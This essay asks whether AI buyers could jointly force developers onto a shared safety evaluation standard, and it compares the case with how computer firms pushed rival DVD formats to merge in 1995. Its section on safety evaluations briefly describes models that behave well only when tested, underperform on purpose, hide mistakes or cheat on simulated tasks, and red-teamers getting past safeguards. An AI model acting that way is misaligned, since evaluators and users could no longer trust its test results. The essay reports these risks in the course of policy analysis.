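# Could AI customers force developers onto one safety evaluation standard, as computer companies did with the DVD?

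## The question, and who buys and sells advanced AI

Most organisations that use advanced AI pay for access to large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few companies can afford to train these models. These developers test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, usually before release, and publish conclusions about how safe the models are. They also make many of the choices about testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, says that a developer can heavily influence the outcome even when it lets outsiders test its models, because it has a large say in when they test, what they look at and what they publish.

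Customers have a stake in those tests and perhaps some power over them, since they could decline to buy. The question is whether developers would give in if the cloud companies and other large customers agreed to boycott any developer that had not accepted one shared standard for safety evaluation.

The idea has a precedent in consumer electronics. In early 1995, Sony and Philips were promoting one video disc, the MultiMedia Compact Disc (MMCD), while Toshiba, Time Warner and their allies were promoting an incompatible one, the Super Density disc (SD). Five computer companies (Apple, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Microsoft) met as the Technical Working Group (TWG), led by IBM's Alan Bell. They declined to endorse either disc and pressed for a single format. According to Wolpin's *The History of DVD (Part 2)* (2007), the camps began to give way after IBM privately told them in late July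 that it was ready to back SD, and by December they had one merged specification, the DVD.

A buyer who demands a common safety test is asking for a standard quite unlike a disc format. The DVD story still appeals to anyone who wants AI companies to agree on safety testing and doubts that legislators will bring that about soon.

### Fire hoses and kettles

A compatibility standard is a specification that lets products work together. Fire-hose couplings are a homely example. When much of Baltimore burned in 1904, fire companies travelled in to help and found that their equipment did not fit the city's hydrants, and the fire spread further than it needed to, as the World Bank's *The Measure of Progress* (2025) recounts. It hardly matters which coupling a city picks. The benefit comes from everyone picking the same one. (Even so, a decade after the National Fire Protection Association published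 a common code, only 287 of 8,000 US cities had adopted it. An obvious shared interest in matching does not guarantee that anyone gets round to it.)

An assurance standard specifies what testers must check, who may do the testing, and what result is good enough to accept a claim about a product. A familiar example is the UL mark on an electric kettle. Underwriters Laboratories, a private organization, tests products for safety and certifies the ones that pass. Kettle users can't inspect the insulation themselves, so they rely on the mark, which is good evidence of safety only if the test was hard to pass and the kettles sold match the one tested. If every kettle maker agreed on a weak test, the shared mark would not be evidence of safety. It could also do harm, because people would stop worrying about whether their kettles were safe.

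The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively* uses a broader term, "quality standard". It compares a measurement standard to a ruler and a quality standard to a marker on the ruler. An assurance standard sets both the required level and who may measure against it.

Buyers who use a boycott to make AI developers agree to an assurance standard would also have to get them to follow it at every release. Once the disc makers had agreed on the DVD format, each had good reason to stick to it, because a disc that departs from the format will not play. But a developer that has agreed to strict safety tests can save money and release sooner by quietly running them badly, and its customers cannot easily tell. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection in such a market, where careful developers pay for real safety work while less careful ones make similar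 claims more cheaply.

An assurance standard can protect the buyers who insist on it even when others ignore it, whereas a compatibility standard has mostly failed if half the industry ignores it. Steam boilers in nineteenth-century Britain come close to a test of this. Parliament left factory boilers unregulated until 1902, and insurance companies inspected them instead, up to five times a year. According to the World Bank, about 6 in every 10,000 British boilers exploded each year in the 1860s, compared with about 2 in every 10,000 insured boilers. Some of that gap probably exists because careful owners were more likely to buy insurance and would have had fewer explosions anyway. And as late as the 1880s, half of all British boilers were uninsured and so uninspected, which left the people living near them unprotected.

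Harm to people other than the buyer is the harder problem for AI. A model that helps somebody make a biological weapon harms people who never bought it, and a bank that chooses a well-tested model does nothing about the badly tested model that someone else chose. The World Bank classifies standards meant to limit harm to outsiders as "mostly mandatory", meaning that the law imposes most of them. AI customers would be trying to achieve through their purchases something that states more often do through legislation.

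### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is a test or review of whether a model can do serious harm, whether it tends to, and whether the safeguards around it work. The term covers four different activities.

Tests of dangerous abilities measure what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. Testers might ask it questions about laboratory procedures, or give it a "capture the flag" exercise in which it tries to break into a practice computer system. These tests are hard to design well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, points out in its report on outside assessment that a quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology, and that a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles.

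Behavioural tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, such as whether it pursues a goal its user never set or hides a mistake. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, or do badly on purpose to look less capable than it is. Brundage and colleagues expect deliberate underperformance to become more likely as models improve.

People who test safeguards assume that the model has a dangerous ability. They try the tricks a criminal would use to talk the model out of its refusals or slip requests past the filters around it.

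The last activity, review of a company's practices, covers what no test of a model can reveal, such as whether a thief could copy the model, whether managers with a launch date can overrule the safety team, and what the company does with models that it uses internally and never releases. Brundage and colleagues put great weight on this, reasoning that a model can cause harm without being sold.

The following example shows how these fit together. The model, Heron, and its numbers are imaginary, but the steps follow the two-stage procedure that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

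Heron's developer has a written policy requiring extra precautions for any model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Biologists list the points at which a would-be weapon maker usually gets stuck, and write 200 laboratory troubleshooting questions about them. The developer sets the threshold at 60 per cent correct, and Heron scores 71. The release can still go ahead, but Heron moves into the second stage, in which the developer has to add safeguards and test whether they work.

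So the developer trains Heron to refuse such questions, adds a filter that screens conversations, and pays a team to get past both. The team finds fourteen ways through in the first week. The developer patches them, and a month later a new team finds one more, which works only some of the time. Meanwhile, another group sets Heron to work on long tasks in a simulated office, gives it chances to cheat, and counts how often it does.

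Somebody now has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer may bring in an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests its models or audits its practices. The evaluator might rerun the 200 questions to see whether the result is again 71, or consider whether they are the right questions. It might also attack the safeguards with its own methods, or check the developer's whole argument for weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum lists several common ones, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

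Finally, the developer publishes a document that summarises the tests and states that Heron, with its safeguards in place, does not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack. This is a safety claim, which is a developer's statement that a model's risk is acceptably low, together with the evidence offered for it.

A customer sees only the result of this process. The developer chose the 60 per cent threshold, commissioned the questions, and judged that one unreliable way past the safeguards was acceptable. A rival might have set the threshold at 80 per cent and truthfully reported that its model fell below it. The claim also goes out of date, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

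An assurance standard would take some of these decisions away from the developer. It might set the threshold, the time attackers get, or the records an outside evaluator must see. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that results from different assessors are hard to compare without technical standards. As with fire hoses, then, buyers would gain something just from every developer using the same tests, though they would gain much more if the tests were good.

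### Who sells, who resells and who buys

The best-known American developers are the six companies that signed the White House accord, a nonbinding safety agreement, on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Stan lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place.

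China also has strong developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Several have published the weights of their models, the files of numbers that make a model work. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run such a model without buying it from its developer, so refusing to buy it has little effect.

Many customers buy access to AI models through cloud distributors rather than directly from the developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and sell access to AI models through the same accounts. A bank that already keeps its data with Amazon can use Anthropic's Claude there without negotiating a separate deal with Anthropic. These three distributors are the closest match today to the five computer companies of 1995, because they are few and large and control a route to the market.

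The three cloud distributors also train models, and each owns part of a developer whose models it resells. By contrast, none of the five computer companies had its own disc format in the contest.

| Company | Main part in the market | Other parts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Developers | Large customers of the cloud companies |
| Google | Developer and cloud distributor | Part-owner of Anthropic |
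| Microsoft | Cloud distributor | Trains models; part-owner of OpenAI; builds other developers' models into its office software |
| Amazon | Cloud distributor | Trains models; part-owner of Anthropic |
| Meta, xAI | Developers | Use their own models in their social networks |
| Nvidia | Seller of AI chips | Trains models |

Google is in the most awkward position because it both distributes and develops models. It could refuse to resell a model that fails the standard, but it would also have to meet the standard itself, and it would be judging its competitors.

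Enterprise buyers are the firms and public bodies that pay to use models in their own work: banks, hospitals, law firms, and software companies that build products on models. They have selfish reasons to want a common standard. Few can evaluate an advanced model themselves, and Brundage and colleagues argue that shared, credible audits would spare them much of that effort and help them show, if something went wrong, that they had taken reasonable care. Buyers cannot rely on government testing for this. Raconteur, a business publication, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute looks for ways round a model's guardrails but does not assess how the model will perform in a particular organisation, which remains responsible for its own use.

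Enterprise buyers, though, may care most about risks that have little to do with biological weapons. A hospital, for example, worries about wrong dosages and leaked records. A standard that buyers wrote for themselves could easily end up strict about those risks and vague about catastrophic ones.

Governments also buy models, and they can test them and pass laws as well. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. They want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strongest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A government that did so would be acting as a customer, but unlike a bank, it could also threaten to regulate.

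### What a joint refusal needs

Four conditions have to hold together, and the failure of any one is probably enough to sink the attempt. They are easiest to take in this order:

1. The threat has to cost the seller something. What counts is buyer leverage: the loss a developer expects if the buyers carry out their threat, compared with the cost of giving in. A developer with more customers than it can serve may not mind losing a few.
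2. The group has to hold. Each member would like the others to do the refusing while it goes on using the best model available, and competitors who agree not to buy from somebody also have competition law to think about.
3. The buyers have to agree on what they are demanding. "One format" is a short demand. "Adequate safety testing" leaves open which tests, which thresholds and which testers.
4. They have to be able to check that they got it. With the DVD, once discs and drives went on sale in late 1996, a buyer could put a disc in a drive and see whether it played. To find out whether Heron really scored 71, and whether 71 meant anything, someone has to go inside the company and look.

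## How computer companies got a single DVD format

### Two discs and the royalties behind them

In the early 1990s, a compact disc held about 680 megabytes, enough for 74 minutes of music or of video no better than VHS. A film with a sharper picture needed several thousand megabytes, even after compression. Two groups of companies found ways to fit that much onto a disc of the same size, partly by making the pits that store the data smaller and packing them closer together.

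Sony and Philips, who had created the CD together, kept their MMCD close to its design. It was a single disc 1.2 millimetres thick that held 3.7 gigabytes on one side. Toshiba and Time Warner's SD was two thinner discs glued back to back, each holding 5 gigabytes, so viewers would have to turn it over to reach the second side. Sony's new president, Nobuyuki Idei, emphasized that inconvenience. Sony and Philips then licensed a technique from 3M for adding a second layer of data, which the laser reads by refocusing. This raised the MMCD's capacity to 7.4 gigabytes without using a second side. Toshiba's camp replied that it could also add a second layer.

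Both camps also wanted the royalties. Sony and Philips earned a fee on every CD sold. The Los Angeles Times, in *Disc Wars* (1995), put it at a nickel a disc, while Bob Doyle, writing for the DTV Group soon after the settlement, put it at more than 25 cents. In *The CD Story* (1998), Kees Schouhamer Immink, the Philips engineer who designed the CD's data coding, cites a forecast of some 5 billion CDs sold worldwide in 1997. Even at a nickel each, that would bring in $250 million a year. Immink later wrote that Philips received most of the royalties. A new disc based on the CD would keep royalties going to Sony and Philips, while SD would give Toshiba, Time Warner and their partners a share of the royalties on the new disc.

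Warren Lieberfarb, who ran Time Warner's home video business, also wanted a disc cheap enough that people would buy films in ordinary shops instead of renting them. Toshiba, which had recently paid $500 million for a minority stake in Time Warner's entertainment businesses, offered to build it.

The sellers had already tried to agree on a format themselves. In July 1993 Toshiba and Time Warner signed a letter of intent with Philips to develop one worldwide standard. The following March, Philips's chairman called Time Warner's chairman to say that Philips would work with Sony instead. The four companies kept talking through 1994, and according to the Los Angeles Times's sources, Toshiba proposed an even swap of the basic CD technology for the higher-capacity disc. Sony and Philips refused because they thought they could make a better disc without help if they had more time. The sellers had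 therefore failed to agree on their own before the computer companies stepped in, which is some evidence that outside pressure made a difference.

### Nine objectives

Philips brought the computer companies in when it asked IBM, in the spring of 1994, to help develop what it described as a second-generation CD-ROM. The fullest account is Wolpin's *The History of DVD* (2007), which quotes Alan Bell of IBM and Koji Hase, the head of Toshiba's DVD effort. Bell and a colleague, along with people from Apple, Compaq and Microsoft, looked at the design in May and again a month later. According to Bell, Philips never mentioned that it was also planning to put films on the disc. He found the project dull and gave it little attention over the summer.

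On 16 December 1994 Sony and Philips announced the MMCD format. They said in their press release that experts from IBM, Apple, Compaq and Microsoft were discussing part of the specification. Readers could easily take this for an endorsement, but the group had met only twice. A Toshiba spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the announcement seemed to mark "the end of collaboration" (*Opening Bell Sounds in Fight to Set Video Disc Standard*). Toshiba's camp announced its rival format, SD, on 24 January 1995. The manufacturers backing it included Matsushita, Hitachi, Pioneer, Thomson, Mitsubishi and JVC, and Time Warner, MGM, MCA and Turner promised films.

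Both camps now wanted the computer experts' support. On 10 February the experts met at a hotel by San Francisco airport, took the name Technical Working Group and made Bell their chairman. To the dismay of the Sony and Philips executives present, the group asked to see SD before recommending anything. On 28 February they watched the bus crash from *The Fugitive* on an SD disc at Warner's studios in Burbank. Wolpin writes that after several technical sessions the group concluded that SD was the better format. It stayed neutral in public, and on 20 and 21 April it met each camp separately to urge them to present one format.

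Sony and Philips tried to get round this. In late April they called a press conference in San Francisco to announce that the makers of most of the world's CD-ROM drives supported the MMCD. Compaq and Hewlett-Packard were rumoured to be coming too, but neither appeared.

The group went public on 3 May. Business Wire's *Requirements For Future High-Capacity Compact-Disc Format Announced By Computer Industry Technical Experts* (1995) carries the full text, which sets out nine objectives for the new disc:

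1. One standard for both television and computers.
2. Drives that can read existing CDs.
3. Compatibility with future discs that users could record on.
4. One file system, meaning one way of arranging files on the disc, for films and computer data and for every type of disc.
5. A cost close to that of current CD-ROM drives and discs, at equal volumes.
6. No compulsory caddy or cartridge around the disc.
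7. No more uncorrectable errors per disc than on a CD in the same conditions.
8. High capacity, with room to grow through extra layers and shorter-wavelength lasers.
9. Good performance both for data that a machine reads straight through, like a film, and for data that it reads in scattered pieces, like computer files.

The list includes no minimum capacity. Capacity was the main concern of the Hollywood studios, which had asked the previous September for a disc that could hold at least 135 minutes of film. The computer companies cared more about errors, cost and having a single format. The last dispute was over a few hundred megabytes, which the computer companies were happy to give up.

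Most of the nine points were not in dispute. Philip Dodds (1995) wrote that autumn, in *Comparing Oranges and Mangoes*, that the group had since reported on the two formats and thought both seemed to meet most of its points, with the obvious exception of the first. Dodds ran a multimedia trade association to which both camps belonged. The file system did need work, because neither camp had provided for computer data. The group turned to a specification already written by a trade body, the Optical Storage Technology Association, and a trimmed version of it let computers read the same discs as video players.

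Bell thought the release worked mainly through the press. Reporters began asking each camp what it thought of the computer industry's demand, and "it put them on the spot", he told Wolpin. Neither camp gave way, at least at first. A joint meeting planned for May near Tokyo did not happen because the Toshiba side withdrew the day before over antitrust worries. Tom Blank, a program manager at Microsoft, told the Los Angeles Times early that summer that he began every meeting with the words "one format" and that both sides rolled their eyes. He thought neither would back down because "they both think they're winning."

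### IBM leans on one camp, then the other

In late July, Bell lost patience, and IBM privately warned that it was ready to endorse SD. Wolpin reported this many years later, with Bell as a witness, but a version of the story was circulating at the time. In Doyle's account for the DTV Group, IBM reportedly told Sony and Philips that it was about to adopt the longer-playing format and gave them a few weeks to work out a compromise.

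In August, Taizo Nishimuro, soon to be Toshiba's president, discreetly visited Sony's offices in Tokyo several times. Sony agreed to concede most points if the merged disc used the MMCD's data coding, and Bell accepted that condition. On 18 August the working group received a letter from Jan Oosterveld of Philips and Teruaki Aoki of Sony, offering to support a single format that combined the best of each. The two companies announced the offer in Berlin on 24 August, just before a large electronics show.

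The Independent's story on that press conference instead traced the offer to a report earlier in the month, in which the computer companies' group had found either format acceptable. That report left Sony and Philips unable to argue that computers needed their disc in particular. The report and IBM's private threat to pick SD could easily both have happened, since the report was the group's public technical judgement and the threat concerned what one company would do next.

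The trade paper TWICE adds that this was one of three offers. Sony and Philips first suggested splitting the market, with SD for films and MMCD for data. That would have ended the format war without meeting the first of the nine objectives. The SD camp rejected their second offer, a unified standard. Sony and Philips sent the third directly to the presidents of the seven main hardware companies on the SD side.

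In Berlin, a Toshiba official told reporters "we foresee no problem in reaching amicable agreement", according to Television Digest (1995). But Toshiba's partners had expected to win outright, and several now resisted adopting their rival's coding. Bell's group used a trade association's annual meeting in Maui, Hawaii, as cover to meet each side for six hours, SD on 7 September and MMCD on 8 September. The SD side argued that the Sony and Philips code would waste capacity, while the MMCD side argued that Toshiba's code was too experimental.

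Around midnight on the 8th, Bell and another IBM executive, Vic Jipson, faxed a one-page report to Pat Toole at IBM's headquarters in New York state. They telephoned him about it at three in the morning. Bell recommended accepting the compromise because nobody in the computer industry cared about the lost capacity. After consulting Lieberfarb, the three men told Sony, Philips, Toshiba and Matsushita in a letter that IBM would endorse the merged format and was "looking forward to a strong public announcement".

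The company that had threatened in July to back SD now backed a compromise that SD's owners did not want. Nishimuro gathered the seven members of his alliance, who voted five to two in favour of it. He wanted a unanimous vote and got it after eight hours. The SD camp announced its acceptance on 15 September but complained in the press release about the "new difficulties" that the changes would cause. According to TWICE's report on the deal, pressure from IBM and other big computer makers, along with the direct appeal to the presidents, moved the alliance's "intransigent members".

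The companies presented the compromise specifications at a computer trade show on 13 November. On 8 December, nine of them announced agreement on the final details, according to Business Wire's *High-density format group adopts digital video disc as name of new technology* (1995).

### Five gigabytes become 4.7

The merged disc is mostly SD. It has SD's two thin discs bonded together, and TWICE lists Toshiba's error correction and denser recording among the parts that survived. Sony and Philips contributed EFMPlus, a code the European Patent Office credits to Immink. The merged disc also kept the option of a second layer on the same side.

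The disc lost capacity because of EFMPlus, its method of encoding data. A player's laser follows a spiral of pits and flat stretches, and the changes between them carry the data. If two changes are too close together, the laser may blur them, and if they are too far apart, the player can lose its timing. Raw computer data can break either limit, so a disc stores each byte, a group of eight ones and zeros, as a longer pattern that keeps the changes a safe distance apart. The choice of patterns also affects how well the laser stays on the track over a scratch or fingerprint.

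Toshiba's code used patterns of 15 units for each byte, and EFMPlus uses 16. With room on the disc for the same number of units, the capacity falls to fifteen-sixteenths of what it was:

5 gigabytes × 15/16 = 4.69 gigabytes

This rounds to the DVD's familiar 4.7. The playing time shrank in the same proportion, from the 142 minutes planned for SD to 133.

| | MMCD | SD | DVD as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
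| Construction | One disc, 1.2 mm thick | Two 0.6 mm discs bonded together | Two 0.6 mm discs bonded together |
| Capacity of one layer | 3.7 gigabytes | 5 gigabytes | 4.7 gigabytes |
| Units stored for each byte | 16 (EFMPlus) | 15 | 16 (EFMPlus) |

Computer companies had good reason to want the less efficient code, because an error can stop a program from running, whereas in a film it may cause only a brief flaw in the picture. According to the DTV Group, IBM told Toshiba's designers that Sony's techniques were better and easier to manufacture, and the computer companies considered SD's techniques adequate for films but not robust enough for data. Immink points out that dirt and scratches also interfered more with SD discs than with CDs, because the cover layer was only 0.6 millimetres thick, which put them nearer to the laser's point of focus. But the thinner layer suited the shorter-wavelength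 lasers that everyone expected to come later.

Wolpin treats EFMPlus as a concession that let Sony save face, and it probably was. But Sony and Philips also secured something more valuable to them, compatibility with existing CDs, which TWICE calls their most critical point. Myers (2023), in *DVD Technology Is Announced*, explains that this compatibility let them go on collecting licence fees from their earlier patents. Toshiba's side had promised in January that its players would handle ordinary CDs, so it may not have given up much by agreeing to this.

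### Whether there was a boycott

In their 3 May release, the five computer companies "strongly encourage" a single format and say their experts "do not plan to choose" between the two on offer. They promise further advice "as each deems appropriate", which leaves each company free to do as it likes. The release doesn't commit anyone to buy or not to buy, and it records no vote to boycott both discs until the two camps merged them, though a popular version of the story includes one.

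Other accounts from the time agree. Dodds calls the nine points recommendations. The Los Angeles Times describes computer makers who tried to "broker a compromise" and designed what they thought was the ideal combination, but could not get either side to accept it. TWICE comes closest to the popular version. It has IBM and other computer makers "demanding a unified DVD system". Later retellings could easily have turned such a demand, from large companies that had endorsed neither disc, into a boycott. But Wolpin, who had the group's chairman as a witness, doesn't mention a vote either, and he says the group publicly promised non-binding recommendations.

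What IBM did in July also counts against the idea. A company that had agreed to shun both discs could not very well threaten to adopt one of them. (It could have broken the agreement, but then one of the other four would probably have complained, and no such complaint appears in any of these accounts.)

Other companies in the computer industry also took sides. Tech Monitor reported that NEC's home electronics arm planned to introduce the Sony and Philips disc as a storage device, and that Mitsumi, a Japanese maker of CD-ROM drives that supplied parts to IBM, had publicly backed the same disc. The working group's membership was also loose. Dodds writes of a "Gang of Seven", the DTV Group adds Fujitsu and Sun Microsystems to the five companies usually listed, and the release invited other computer companies to call Bell if they wanted to take part.

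The group may have voted in private, but the evidence suggests only that five large customers announced that they wanted one format and withheld their endorsements, and that IBM, the most influential of them, then threatened to endorse one side. The decisive step in 1995 was apparently IBM's alone, which is a reason for caution about hoping that AI customers will refuse together.

Wolpin seems to overstate IBM's power. Wolpin argues that all the contestants were in the computer business or wanted to be, and that nobody could be in it without being "IBM-compatible", so they would have had to accept whatever IBM recommended. But between February and July, the camps ignored the group's recommendation as long as it was only a recommendation.

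### Who applied the pressure

There is little evidence that Louis Gerstner, IBM's chief executive, played the leading part, as some later accounts claim. In those accounts, the working group recruited him to press the heads of the rival companies. Myers includes Gerstner among the key figures in a reference-book entry written nearly three decades later, but reports only that he "encouraged this mediation". Wolpin names Bell, Jipson and Toole but not Gerstner, in a narrative detailed enough to include who telephoned whom at three in the morning. TWICE's report on the settlement does not mention him either.

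Gerstner may well have approved the letter. It committed IBM to a format and was addressed to four of the largest electronics companies in the world, so a chief executive would normally hear about it. The final offer from Sony and Philips went to company presidents, so the talks had certainly risen above the engineers. These facts make a call from Gerstner plausible, but they are not evidence that he made one.

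Bell's own claims were modest at first. A notice for a talk he gave in 1996, preserved in CED Magic's *Memories of VideoDisc*, credits the working group with "an important role" in bringing the two formats together. The deal adopted Immink's code, but his memoirs are about the making of the CD. They describe a similar moment in 1980, when engineers from Sony and Philips were deadlocked over the CD's coding. Norio Ohga of Sony telephoned to tell them that if they could not decide within a week, management would decide for them. The engineers then reached a decision, so evidently both companies could merge two designs when someone senior enough set a deadline.

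Wolpin's account deserves some caution too. He puts the September meetings at a hotel in Waikiki, which is on a different island from Maui. More seriously, Bell and Hase both worked for Warner by the time he wrote, and Warner had backed SD. That may have influenced the recollection that the experts thought SD clearly superior. The Warner connection matters less for the July threat, because the DTV Group's account of it dates from 1995 or 1996, when Bell was still at IBM.

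### What Hollywood contributed

The film studios were pressing for a better disc before the computer companies took an interest. In May 1994 Lieberfarb organised seven studios into an advisory committee, which published twelve requirements in September, including the 135 minutes of playing time, several languages and a parental lock. SD met the requirements, but the Sony and Philips disc did not. Executives who saw both demonstrated that month worried that long films would not fit on the lower-capacity disc. One recalled asking about this and being told, in effect, that it didn't matter because 90 per cent of films would fit.

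This gave SD an early lead, and it may also have won over Matsushita, the world's largest consumer electronics company. Sony and Philips had hoped that Matsushita would join their announcement in December 1994. It withdrew at the last minute, and Matsushita officials told the Los Angeles Times that MCA/Universal, the studio it owned at the time, had talked it into changing sides. (Other observers pointed out that Toshiba had also built some of Matsushita's technology into SD.)

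Tech Monitor reported a belief that Hollywood was so determined to have one standard that the studios would all back the same disc, perhaps a compromise between the two. The studios came fairly close. After the SD announcement, according to American Cinematographer (1995), Sony offered to study the rival specifications with the aim of agreeing on a single format, but then refused to support SD. By the summer, Richard Cohen of MGM/UA, who headed the studios' committee, said he couldn't believe sensible business people would fail to compromise, but that they seemed to be failing.

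The studios were badly placed to arbitrate. Time Warner was backing one of the formats, and Lieberfarb had founded the committee partly to undercut the other side. Sony owned a studio, and Disney had not yet chosen. Most of the computer companies wanted a good disc and did not much care whose it was. The computer companies' role fits well with *Systemic Innovation and the Virtues of Going Virtual*, an academic study of the case, which argues that a contest between two such alliances tends to end in a hybrid standard, because the alliances are willing to compromise and because important companies elsewhere in the chain can set themselves up as arbitrators.

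But IBM's threat in July would have been much weaker without Hollywood. Most of the studios and most of the big electronics manufacturers already backed SD. Sony and Philips were relying on the computer industry to make up the difference, and IBM was threatening to take that support away. It is hard to say how much of the result was due to IBM and how much to the studios.

### What the agreement left open

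The studios could still hold out after the hardware was settled, though TWICE supposed in September 1995 that they had little choice but to go along. They wanted protection against copying first, because a digital disc would give pirates a perfect original. The studios' trade association and the electronics manufacturers' association agreed on a scheme and sought a law to back it. The computer industry objected that the scheme would stop people from using discs in their computers as they used other data, and in the spring of 1996 the working group that had brought the two format camps together walked out of the talks.

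In May, Bell helped to organise a new group, this time including studios, record companies, electronics firms and computer firms. On 29 October 1996 it endorsed a scrambling system from Matsushita. The first player went on sale in Japan a few days later, and players reached American shops early the next year. Most studios still held back because they feared for their videotape sales and didn't want to pay Warner a few cents on every disc. Disney and Universal signed up in the autumn of 1997, Paramount's films arrived in August 1998, and Fox took most of another year. Lieberfarb had to bargain to get Paramount and Fox, and one of the inducements was better pricing for Blockbuster, a video rental chain with the same owner as Paramount.

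The nine companies never fully settled the question of royalties, a major cause of their quarrel. In December 1995 they promised to discuss licensing their patents. *Philips Shops DVD Patents* (Los Angeles Times, September 1996) reported that Philips would license its own patents along with those of Sony, Toshiba and Matsushita, while six other companies had either decided not to join or not yet made up their minds. Toshiba and Matsushita never completed that deal and instead formed a second pool with Time Warner, Hitachi, JVC and Mitsubishi. According to TWICE, this pool charged 4 per cent of the price of a player, with a minimum of $4, and 7.5 cents for each disc. Philips and Sony, whom Pioneer had joined, had originally planned to charge 2.5 per cent and 4.5 cents. Thomson licensed its patents alone. Disc manufacturers therefore had to pay three sets of patent holders to use one specification.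 The buyers had asked for a single format, but none of their nine objectives mentioned a single licence.

The computer companies had also asked for recordable discs compatible with everything else, but the agreement did not hold for these. Manufacturers brought out rival kinds of recordable DVD, and a disc recorded on one company's machine would often not play on another's. Widescreen Review's *DVD Compatibility Plan Presented At PC Expo Press Event* (2000) reports that in June 2000 Bell, still at IBM, presented a plan for a logo to show shoppers which products worked with several kinds of disc. Such a logo helps people live with several formats, whereas in 1995 Bell could insist on one. Wolpin's explanation is that IBM "no longer has the muscle" to get the companies to negotiate.

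Companies split again over high-definition discs. Sony, Philips, Matsushita and others backed Blu-ray, Toshiba and NEC backed HD DVD, and both formats went on sale in 2006. Invention & Technology's *DVD Takes The Day* says the two were never merged because there was no objective and powerful mediator, as IBM had been for the DVD. This is one of several possible reasons, but it is plausible because the sellers were largely the same companies and had seen how profitable a single format was. Many customers put off buying either kind of player until Toshiba gave up on HD DVD in early 2008.

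## How a refusal to buy changes the sellers' choice

In 1995 both disc camps wanted the industry to settle on one format, but each wanted its own. Game theorists call this a "battle of the sexes", after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) use it as their basic model in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, a survey of the economics of standards. Each side gets something if they choose different designs, more if they agree on either design, and a bonus if they agree on its own. When the bonus is small, almost any way of reaching agreement will work, including a single meeting. When the bonus is large, as it was in 1995 because of the prospect of disc royalties, each side pushes hard for its own design.

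### The odds at which a camp settles

To see what buyers can change, suppose a made-up case in which each camp values outright victory at 10, a merged format at 6, and a format war at 3.

A standards war is worth less to sellers than a merger because it shrinks the market. Shoppers who fear buying the losing disc tend to wait, and Farrell and Simcoe cite research finding that the mere announcement of DIVX, a competitor to the DVD, temporarily slowed the DVD's adoption. Both sides can also lose, and Kretschmer and Muehlfeld (2006), in *Co-Opetition and Prelaunch in Standard-Setting for Developing Technologies*, give the example of quadraphonic (four-channel) sound, whose failure people often blame on its makers' inability to agree on one system. Kretschmer and Muehlfeld describe conceding as taking a smaller share of a larger pie.

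Each camp can offer to merge, which brings it 6, or hold out, which brings 10 if the rival gives way and 3 if it doesn't. Call the chance that the rival gives way *q*, as the camp itself estimates it. Holding out is then worth

10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 7*q*

This is more than 6 only if *q* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. So a camp will hold out even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to stand firm than to give in. Both camps can easily be that optimistic at once. The Microsoft manager who complained that both sides thought they were winning was describing this situation.

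Now suppose that the large buyers refuse both discs until there is only one. Victory is still worth 10 and a merger 6, because the buyers come back in either case. But a format war now means paying for factories to make discs that the computer industry won't buy. If that is worth −2, holding out is worth

10*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 12*q* − 2

and this is more than 6 only if *q* is above 67 per cent. A camp that put its chances at 50 per cent would have held out before the refusal and would settle after it.

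The example is too simple in at least one way, because it values an offer to merge at 6 even when the rival is holding out. A rival in that position could probably insist on better terms. If the offer is worth only 4 in that case, a camp holds out whenever *q* is above 20 per cent without the refusal and above 60 per cent with it, so the refusal makes more difference than in the first version.

A refusal to buy also gives a camp no reason to settle if that camp is certain its rival will fold, however bad the buyers make the format war. Because the refusal hurts both camps, each may decide that the other will give in first. If the refusal raises a camp's estimate of the chance that its rival will fold from 50 to 70 per cent, that camp keeps holding out.

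Sellers try to influence each other's estimates too, usually by committing themselves in public. Kretschmer and Muehlfeld describe how Sony and Philips announced the CD's technical features before a standards conference that the Japanese industry ministry had scheduled for the spring of 1981. Matsushita and its subsidiary JVC, which had a competing design, then declared their support for the CD. The CD went from intensive development to a standard in less than three years, without any boycott. Sony and Philips may have hoped for something similar when they announced the MMCD in December 1994, but Toshiba's side had enough allies to respond with its own announcement.

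### IBM's threat changed the odds instead

IBM's private threat in July 1995 worked differently from a refusal because it favoured one camp. Suppose both camps began with *q* at 50 per cent and so were holding out. Once IBM was ready to endorse SD, Sony and Philips could hardly expect Toshiba's side to give in. If their *q* fell to 20 per cent, holding out was worth 4.4 to them, less than the 6 they would get by settling. But the same threat gave Toshiba's side more reason to hold out, which was worth 8.6 if its *q* rose to 80 per cent.

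This fits what happened next. Sony and Philips offered a compromise in August, but the SD camp was unenthusiastic because, Wolpin writes, SD looked like the winner. IBM's threat was probably not the only reason for that confidence. According to the DTV Group, the SD camp had so many partners that it had already "smelled victory" when Sony proposed its two-layer disc.

IBM got the second camp, the SD companies, to move by endorsing the compromise in September. They could no longer hope to win with IBM's backing, and Sony and Philips had no reason to concede more now that IBM supported the merged disc. If the SD camp thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Sony and Philips would concede more anyway, holding out was worth 3.7. Two of the camp's seven members still voted against the compromise at first, perhaps because they thought the chance was higher or had more to lose from a merger.

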